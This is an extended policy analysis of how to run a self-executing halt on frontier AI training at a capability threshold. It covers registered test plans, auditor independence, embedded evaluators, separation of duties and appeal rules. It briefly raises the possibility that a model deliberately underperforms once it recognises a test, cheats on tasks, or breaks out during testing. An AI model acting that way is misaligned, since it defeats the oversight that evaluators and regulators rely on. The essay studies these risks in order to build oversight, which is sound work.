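| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people to each group if the first 20 show no effect | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account or ignore it | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three groups or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

The simulations show what can happen in small experiments, not how often it happens in practice. The incentive under a halt is also the opposite, since a psychologist usually wants to find an effect and a developer wants a low score. But the same freedom to choose can produce either result, and an AI evaluator has more than four choices to make.

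Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers disclose their choices rather than register them. Researchers would decide beforehand when to stop collecting data, then report every measure, group and exclusion so that readers could discount a fragile result. That works for a journal article, but under a self-executing halt the score takes effect before any reader can discount it, so the evaluator has to settle these choices in advance.

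Fixing the test plan in advance doesn't ensure that different evaluators will make the same choices. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records on 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant difference and nine didn't. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of background factors, such as a player's position and height. Neither the analysts' expertise nor the ratings they gave each other's methods explained the spread in estimates.

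The full range exaggerates the disagreement, since 26 of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. The estimates also came from a single, complicated data set. Still, Silberzahn and colleagues point out that pre-registration would not have removed the variation, because 29 teams could have registered 29 different plans. Whoever writes the test plan for a halt can therefore decide the outcome, and registration only ensures that they choose the plan before seeing the results.

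### What happened in medicine

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had publicly registered the main outcome of every later trial before publication, but of none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome at the end, they might have reported success about as often as in the earlier trials.

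Every later trial was in the registry and no earlier one was, so this observational comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were also first funded before the registry opened in 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them after they had begun. Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't call registration the cause. Their 8% is also unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

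Registration achieves little if nobody compares the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them (87%), the published outcomes differed from the planned ones and the article didn't say so. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without declaring them. *COMPare* accepted any change that an article declared. It didn't assess whether the undeclared changes had biased the conclusions, and some were probably harmless.

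They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter. Editors at a third, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, replied that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, as the editors said, but readers can't judge the reason for a change they don't know about. For one trial, two registries and a protocol from the same period gave three different sets of outcomes.

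Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. That is very little work compared with a training run that may cost billions, so a halt rule should require someone to compare the evaluator's report with the registered plan before the score counts. The rule should also specify which copy of the plan is authoritative.

### Registered tests of AI models

A few AI researchers have begun to register their test plans. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded its predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before testing three leading models. Software takes a digital fingerprint of the plan and checks it whenever anyone updates the project, so nobody can change the plan without leaving a visible trace. If the researchers later find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the registered file unchanged.

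*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the risk that a researcher who already has a model will secretly test it under several plans and then register the most convenient one. ("P-hacking" means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.) The study tried out its method on 14 existing models, registered the protocol on 25 March 2026 with a rule for which future models would count, and later ran the protocol on six models released after that date. It concerns research that uses language models as a tool, but the same precaution would suit tests of a halt.

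Other proposals would make registration more common:

- *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks whether evaluators publicly registered their design before building the test, including how they would choose and exclude tasks.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require high-risk organisations to register research plans with verification authorities. This is meant mainly to stop people from doing restricted research by accident, though it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to.
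- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might eventually have to give regulators a risk assessment, including testing plans, before a frontier training run.
- Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent body, not the developer, to define a completed review in advance, "or the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed".

None of these involves a registered test whose result would stop training. Such tests appear to be rare or nonexistent, although a developer could keep a dated plan in private. Even outside approval of test plans is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company 25% on this point because the company seeks outside input only when it sees fit and uses that input more for information than for validation.

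### A registration for the 16-hour rule

An evaluator could file the following plan under the specimen rule before the developer starts training the model. The dates, figures and suite are invented. The suite would need more long tasks than METR's, since METR's scores become unreliable above 16 hours.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The last one saved before 1 March 2027, without refusal training or classifiers. The developer publishes its digital fingerprint that day. |
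| Suite version | Version 3.0, including its tasks, human times, scoring code and curve-fitting code. |
| Harness | The agent software that the developer's own researchers use in February 2027, with all its memory features on. |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, with no limit in dollars. |
| Attempts | Eight per task, all of which count. The model submits one answer per attempt and gets no feedback. |
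| Exclusions | Only attempts in which equipment failed before the model answered. The evaluator also publishes the score with these counted as failures. |
| Cheating | Counts as failure. If the model cheats in more than 10% of attempts at tasks of 8 hours or longer, the run is invalid. |
| Graders | Software where possible. Otherwise two people who don't know the running score, and a third if they disagree. |
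| Decision rule | The model has reached the threshold if the point estimate is 16 hours or more. |
| Deadline | 20 business days after the evaluator receives the checkpoint. Without a valid score by then, training pauses until there is one. |
| Deviations | A named reviewer from outside both organisations approves or rejects each request without seeing any scores. |
| Publication | A public registry, on the day of filing. The tasks stay private but their digital fingerprint is public. Any deviation appears there within a day. |

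Entries like these would have settled several disputes from earlier sections. The suite entry would have specified which of METR's scores for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 or 320 minutes, counted against a 5-hour threshold. The harness entry would have specified which of GPT-6 Astra's scores counted, 62.7% or 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had one official time horizon instead of three, or its test would have been invalid and led to a pause. A similar document for Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold would have had to specify whether an expected doubling was enough, and over what period.

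Other disputes would remain. Graders would still have to decide whether a shortcut that the task's designer never imagined is cheating. Specifying one checkpoint in the plan doesn't settle whether four copies working as a team count as "a model". Registration also can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed because it recognised the test, or whether time horizon was the wrong thing to measure.

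A plan can also contain a plain mistake, such as a scoring script that rejects correct answers. The physics researchers leave such mistakes in place, which is sensible when the worst outcome is a spoiled experiment. Under a self-executing halt, a mistake could stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one continue, so the evaluator needs a way to correct it. Once the reviewer has approved a correction, the evaluator should publish the score both with and without it. *Frontier Lag*, a registered study, lists its departures from its plan.

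### Why a fixed plan may understate a model

The main objection to registering a test plan is that good evaluators learn as they go. They watch where a model gets stuck, then change the prompt, add a tool or give it more time. An evaluator who had registered the original ARC-AGI-3 harness for Sol would have had to report 13.3% on the public games, even after learning that better settings gave 38.3%.

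Testing methods also change quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". A six-month-old plan may leave out a technique that everybody now uses. The harness entry in the specimen registration partly allows for this by specifying whatever software the developer's researchers are using in February. But if the researchers haven't found the model's best settings by then, the evaluator can't use those settings.

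Registering the test plan before the model exists is the best protection against bias because it prevents secret trials. But it makes this problem worse, since the evaluator must choose methods when they know least about the model. Drug researchers have less of this difficulty because they have usually settled on a dose in smaller trials before they plan a large one.

An evaluator could copy that sequence by registering a procedure instead of exact settings. The plan might allow ten working days to adapt the prompts and harness on practice tasks. The evaluator would then lock the settings and run the scored tasks once. Simmons and colleagues similarly allow exploratory research if researchers label it as exploratory or follow it with an exact repeat of whatever worked. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also has two stages. If preliminary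 tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, the company runs deeper ones with fine-tuning and tools.

Practice tasks let the evaluator adapt to the model without seeing how each change affects the official score. But these tasks have to resemble the scored ones, and long tasks are scarce and expensive to make. An evaluator who wants a low score can also put in little effort during the ten days.

### Adding an open-ended run

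Drafters could instead require two runs, one fixed and one open-ended. The evaluator carries out the fixed run exactly as registered, and the result is binding. In the open-ended run, the evaluator may try any prompt, tool or kind of fine-tuning. A score of 16 hours or more in the open-ended run also stops training, but a lower score never cancels a halt from the fixed run.

A low score cannot cancel a halt, because it may only reflect poor elicitation. Otherwise, the developer could keep commissioning low-effort tests until one produced a low score.

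The drawback is a higher rate of false halts, because the model now has more than one chance to cross the threshold by luck. Take a model far enough below 16 hours that any single test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it above. If the tests are independent, the chance of a false halt is:

| Design | Chance of a false halt |
|---|---|
| Fixed run only | 5% |
| Fixed run, plus one open-ended test | 9.75% |
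| Fixed run, plus 20 open-ended tests with different settings | 66% |

Under the point-estimate rule, a single test of a model just below 16 hours gives the wrong result about half the time. A second test raises the chance of at least one wrong result to three-quarters.

Real tests of the same model on the same tasks are not independent, so the 66% is probably too high. In another simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher checked for an effect after every new pair of participants, up to 41 times. The checks used overlapping data, so the false positive rate was 22% rather than the 88% expected from 41 independent checks, but that was still more than four times the nominal rate.

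Whether this is acceptable depends on how many missed halts the open-ended run prevents. Suppose 20 of 100 models have reached the threshold. The fixed run catches 60% of them and wrongly stops 5% of the other 80. The open-ended run catches 70% and wrongly stops 20%, and its errors are independent of the fixed run's.

| Design | False halts | Missed halts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed run only | 4 | 8 |
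| Both runs | 19.2 | 2.4 |

Adding the open-ended run causes about 15 more false halts and prevents between 5 and 6 missed ones. The run is worth including if a missed halt is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false one. Someone who fears a catastrophe would readily accept this tradeoff, but a developer whose harmless model had to stop could fairly complain.

A confirmation step would remove most of the extra false halts. Whenever one of the 20 settings gives a score above 16 hours, the evaluator repeats the test once with the same setting on new tasks, and training stops only if the model scores above 16 hours again. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a false halt from both runs together falls from 66% to about 9.6%. A setting that really brings out the ability will usually do so a second time, though some missed halts will return. The evaluator would need a reserve of unused long tasks,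 and the rule would have to specify whether training pauses during the repeat.

The open-ended run also needs some registered limits, even though the evaluator can choose any method. Without an end date and a budget, an evaluator who dislikes the developer can keep looking until something works, and a friendly one can stop after an afternoon. A log of every attempt would let the certifier see whether a high score was the first result or the fortieth.

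## Who should hold each decision

A registered test plan refers to an evaluator, a reviewer and a certifier, but it doesn't specify who fills these roles. The choice matters because the roles still require judgment. A developer, a contractor hoping for more work and a civil servant with an anxious minister would face different temptations.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means giving different steps to different people so that nobody controls the outcome alone. In bookkeeping, one clerk approves an invoice, another sends the money and a third compares the accounts with the bank statement, so a thief needs accomplices. The laboratory that tested Landaluze broke a similar rule when one analyst handled both of his samples.

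Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines several of these duties, since he both interprets the policy and helps to amend it. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who publicly defended the redactions in METR's November report. He may do all of this conscientiously, but fewer people can catch his mistakes than if the jobs were separate.

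Copying the bookkeepers' method directly would weaken a halt. Bookkeepers mainly worry about wrongful payments, so they can safely require everyone's agreement before money moves. Suppose five people each handle one step of a halt, any of them can block it, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving way to the developer. The chance that at least one gives way is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if one person handled every step. If each also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a halt, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. Dividing the work therefore protects the developer far better than the public, unless the rule specifies what happens when a step stalls.

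Drafters can fix this by requiring everyone's agreement to continue training. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This rule will cause more false halts, so the people at each station need narrow questions to answer.

One possible division for a capability halt is:

| Duty | Who could hold it | Who should not |
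|---|---|---|
| Write the trigger | A legislature, or the states or companies that sign the agreement | The evaluator or certifier, who would be writing their own instructions |
| Maintain the test suite | A standards body or government institute | Developers, and whoever runs the official test |
| Run the test | An accredited evaluator, assigned at random | The developer, which supplies the model and its own results |
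| Settle disputes over tasks and grades | Technical reviewers who don't know the score | The people who graded the answers |
| Certify the result | One named official with a deadline | Anyone who ran the test or has a stake in a developer |
| Hear appeals | A court or a standing expert panel | The certifier |
| Lift the halt | A regulator, after a new test by a different evaluator | The developer, or the certifier alone |

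METR currently designs its own suite, runs it and calculates the horizons. This is efficient, because people who watch a model fail are often the first to notice a broken task. If the results could trigger a halt, though, the same staff could see how each repair would change the outcome before deciding whether to make it. Evaluators should report faults, and a maintainer who hasn't seen the scores should decide on the repairs.

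The decision to lift a halt also belongs with someone other than the original certifier. A certifier who has declared that a model reached 16 hours may be slow to admit a mistake, or too quick to admit one after months of complaints from the developer.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Access | Incentives | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most | Complete | Gains from a low score | Immediate | To its board and investors |
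| Paid auditor | Good if it specialises | Set by contract | Wants the client to hire it again | Weeks | To its client, and to a licensing body if one exists |
| Embedded evaluator | Good, and grows with time inside | Close to an employee's | Needs the developer's goodwill | Days for many questions | Mainly through its reputation |
| Government institute | Strong in some fields, such as hacking | By agreement, or by right if a law provides it | Influenced by ministers' aims | Weeks | To ministers and legislators |
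| International agency | Must recruit its experts | Whatever member states grant | Must keep powerful members on board | Probably months | To member states |
| Court or expert panel | Strong on rules or on one science | What the parties submit | Little stake if members have no industry ties | Days for an urgent order, months for a full ruling | Published reasons and further appeal |

The developer knows the model best but also has the strongest motive to avoid a halt, so under the rule it should contribute its knowledge but not make the decision. The developer can supply the best harness and explain a strange result, and an evaluator can check both the harness and the explanation.

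A government institute doesn't profit from the model, but it has political interests. NDTV reports that Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. An official in such a government might be more reluctant to stop a leading American company than a foreign one. An international agency would face less pressure from any single government. But it would compete for the same few experts, and a powerful member could threaten to leave.

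Much of an appeal should be about whether the certifier followed the rule, considered only permitted evidence and acted before the deadline. Courts are better at deciding these questions than at measuring a time horizon, for which they are a poor choice.

### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

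- Each plant received an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while the engineers' checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings sat just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest people.

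Changing who chose and paid the auditor affected the plants' pollution as well as the audit reports. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A drafter who copies only the central pool may not get the full effect. The rechecks may matter a great deal, because an auditor who is paid the same whatever they report can still save effort by inventing a number.

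AI tests are also harder to recheck. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure it again, but a capability test has no true second sample to check the first result against. Gujarat had enough plants and auditors to make random assignment meaningful, whereas there are few leading AI developers and evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could also already punish plants, so an honest report had consequences.

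The conflict of interest also takes a different form in AI. Gujarat's auditors depended on fees, but METR takes no payment and depends on the developer for access. A pool would make a commercial auditor independent of its client, but it wouldn't guarantee METR access. To make METR similarly independent, the rules for a halt would have to give it a legal right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

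### Assigning and paying evaluators

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a system close to Gujarat's in a framework for governments. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims.

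Anthropic recognises that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. If one of three evaluators is lenient, a company that chooses its own evaluator can use that one every time, while random assignment gives it the lenient one in about a third of tests.

The rating of evaluators is the weak point, because Anthropic's example of a criterion is the rigour of their public reasoning, which may omit the most important evidence. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This helps readers see what is missing, but not judge it. Agencies would learn more by having a second team rerun some tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and rating evaluators on how often the reruns exposed a serious error.

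*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) would add rules requiring auditors to declare their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants. They favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already do this kind of work, so some contributors have an interest in the market the paper proposes to create.

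One proposal would let a company correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Outsiders will find it hard to tell corrections from influence unless they can compare versions. METR made this possible in May by publishing both the original and the updated text of a review of Anthropic, with an appendix on the differences.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a fund run by an independent body. Under their draft terms, no contributor may supply more than 20% of the body's money, and the body must have two years of funding before it publishes its first judgment. A 20% cap requires at least five contributors, and with exactly five, the departure of any one would breach it. The developers might still all prefer a lenient evaluator, even if they pool their money. A levy fixed by law would be safer than a budget they renegotiate each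 year.

All these schemes need more evaluators than now exist. Anthropic's framework says that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist, and proposes licences, funding for new organisations and, eventually, government evaluators who could replace private ones. Until then, random assignment may not be random in practice. If only three teams are qualified and two have a conflict of interest or no free staff, the third must be chosen.

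### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and has much the same access as staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses too much. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, arose much earlier in development than the point at which a final checkpoint would be tested. Apollo says it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers accepted the argument, but the Hugging Face example is strong.

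Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

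According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture from its evaluators because they may also work for competitors, but it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. Under a halt, the architecture might help a certifier decide whether a system is one model or several working together, so the rule should make it available for that purpose. Clubic also reports that the six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects secrets but also prevents those colleagues from checking the team's reasoning.

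Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 |

METR is at level 3. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is at level 1. An evaluator who needs the developer's approval to publish would be a poor choice for a halt, since the developer could block publication of a score of 16 hours.

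OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. Less is known about the access that followed. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident for its August report, but only after it had happened. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing that findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Experts also objected that each company chooses its own reviewers, which the June framework's random assignment was meant to prevent.

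Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from the security industry. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell, of Suzu Labs, thought the arrangement was better than none, but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expected six people to miss things if they had to read everything an employee could read while also designing their own tests. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

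Krell's objection is weaker for a self-executing halt, because checking one score against a registered plan takes much less work than auditing a whole company. It still applies to concealment, because six people may not have time to find out that the developer got a higher score in private.

METR takes no fees and is funded by donations, but it also has ties to the industry. METR's *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". Free tokens are unavoidable for a test, but for other research they are a benefit that METR could lose. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. That background is hard to avoid in a small field, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that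 many of the people able to do this work have worked for a developer or will later.

METR has been unusually frank about how its need for companies' cooperation affects it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes giving companies a "silent exit option", which suggests that a company could withdraw without publicity. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these were reasonable concessions in a voluntary pilot. But a halt couldn't allow a silent exit, because a developer would leave as soon as a score looked dangerous.

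### Who may stop a run

METR's staff can inspect, ask questions and publish, but they can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this the main fault in Anthropic's plan. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision also has independent funding, escalating warnings and, as a last step, the power to act.

One proposal would give an embedded supervisor the authority to stop actions on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a senior person at the developer, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One named person would hold the authority to stop an action, and the developer couldn't dismiss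 that person.

A supervisor that has a power may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that a supervisor's decisions not to act also be recorded and reviewed. They admit that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They propose that the stops take effect only after enough developers have signed, and they expect lasting supervision to need a law.

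A supervisor who stops a run on their own judgment is ordering a halt, which invites lobbying. A self-executing rule should reserve that power for emergencies the trigger doesn't cover, such as a model breaking out during a test. For the 16-hour threshold, the supervisor needs only enough control of the chips to carry out the halt once the certifier declares that the threshold has been met.

The European Commission has had legal powers of this kind since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model through an interface or to its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual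 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fine, so the court provides most of the separation between these roles. The Commission also has to judge what risk is serious enough to act on, as the institutes would under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty. Its power to restrict or recall models applies to those on the European market, so a developer could comply and still train the next model elsewhere.

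Anthropic's framework includes a narrower option for legislators, under which an agency could act only on listed violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't rely on its own assessment of the risk. In one version, it would also have to ask a court for any remedy, such as a ban on further deployment. This is a good way to limit an agency, but it makes the evaluator's finding decisive, so developers would have even more reason to shop for a lenient evaluator. The remedies also apply to deployment, not training.

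### What divided duties cost

Dividing the decisions among separate bodies takes time. Suppose the evaluator needs 28 days, the technical reviewers 14, the certifier 14 and the appeal panel 30. If training stops only after the appeal, the developer can keep training for 86 days after handing over the checkpoint. If training stops when the evaluator files a score of 16 hours, and the other steps follow during the halt, the developer can train for only 28 days. Delays in the later steps then prolong the halt, so each of those steps needs a deadline to protect the developer from a slow official.

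Divided duties also let each body blame another. After a missed halt, the evaluator could say it only reported the score, the certifier could say it relied on the evaluator, and the maintainer could say nobody had mentioned a faulty task. Something like this happened with the 23 Chinese swimmers, whose case passed from a ministry to a national agency and then to WADA. Naming one person for each step helps, provided that person must also explain a decision to do nothing.

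Finally, the separate parties can collude, even without a bribe. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer may read a doubtful answer generously, and a certifier who trained with the evaluator may not look closely. Gujarat had already limited how many years in a row an auditor could inspect the same plant, but false reports were still common. Random assignment makes it harder to arrange favours in advance, but an embedded evaluator needs to stay long enough to learn how the company works to be useful. One organisation could stay embedded and rotate its staff, as bank supervisors do, while a different organisation runs the official test.

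### One certifier or a panel

A single certifier can act quickly, without waiting for a quorum, and is easy to hold responsible because everyone knows who signed and whose reasons to examine. But a developer then has only one person to persuade, hire or discredit, and *Bowsher v. Synar* shows how much may depend on who can dismiss that person.

A panel is harder to capture and can combine knowledge of statistics, software and law. How well it does depends on the voting rule. Suppose that each certifier independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time:

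| Who must find that the threshold is reached | Halts when it should | Halts when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| A single certifier | 80% | 20% |
| All three members of a panel | 51% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 99% | 49% |

A three-member panel deciding by majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single certifier. In practice the gain would be smaller, because all three members would read the same evaluator's report and could share its errors. Members may also hide their doubts, as some firms on the Determinations Committees seem to. According to NDTV, METR's team had some disagreements over its November findings. A single published conclusion can easily hide such disagreements, so a panel should publish its votes and dissents.

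For a trigger based on a score, one certifier seems better than a panel at the first stage, because the question is narrow, a deadline matters, and the list of permitted reasons for rejecting a score leaves little for three people to debate. A panel suits the appeal, where the cases will be difficult. It would also suit a trigger written in words, such as OpenAI's Critical level, because that requires broader judgment, which makes one person's view less reliable.

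The right to appeal has to cover refusals to halt as well as halts. A developer will contest a halt it thinks is mistaken, but the people put at risk by a missed halt don't have the records they would need to appeal. The evaluator, or a public advocate with access to the full report, could appeal for them. Otherwise the panel would hear only complaints that a certifier had been too strict, and certifiers would learn that they are never overruled for being too lenient.

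### When the bodies disagree

Somebody has to know whether the chips should be running while a score is under appeal, or when the appeal ends in a tie. For example, an evaluator might report 17 hours and appeal after the certifier rejects the score because of a leaked task. The four members who hear the appeal might then split evenly.

The case for a default halt is that stopping keeps more options open. A developer can resume later from the same checkpoint, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they're public or stolen. A default halt also gives the developer a reason to settle the dispute quickly, as putting the burden of proof on the developer would.

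Letting work continue by default protects the developer from a single mistaken or hostile official. If one dissent can stop a company's work, a rival needs to influence only one person. Repeated halts over faulty tasks would also weaken support for the rule, and members could leave if the rule rests on a contract or treaty.

Two of the 2026 proposals combine the defaults by letting the halt take effect first but lapse if nobody confirms it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. Anthropic's framework suggests that, when a catastrophe may be imminent, an agency could impose a remedy before a court rules, with the remedy ending after a set period unless the court upholds it. Under either proposal, a developer could escape the halt by keeping the reviewing body busy until the period ran out. The rule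 should require a decision before the period ends and name a substitute body in case the first fails to decide.

The default can also depend on what the developer wants to do next. If it wants to publish the weights, the halt should stay in force until someone rules on the dispute, because publication can't be reversed. Another month of training is easier to undo because the developer can delete the new checkpoints, although a more capable model might do harm inside the company first. The case for letting an unconfirmed halt lapse is therefore stronger for training, provided that an embedded evaluator keeps testing the model and a new score of 16 hours stops the run again.
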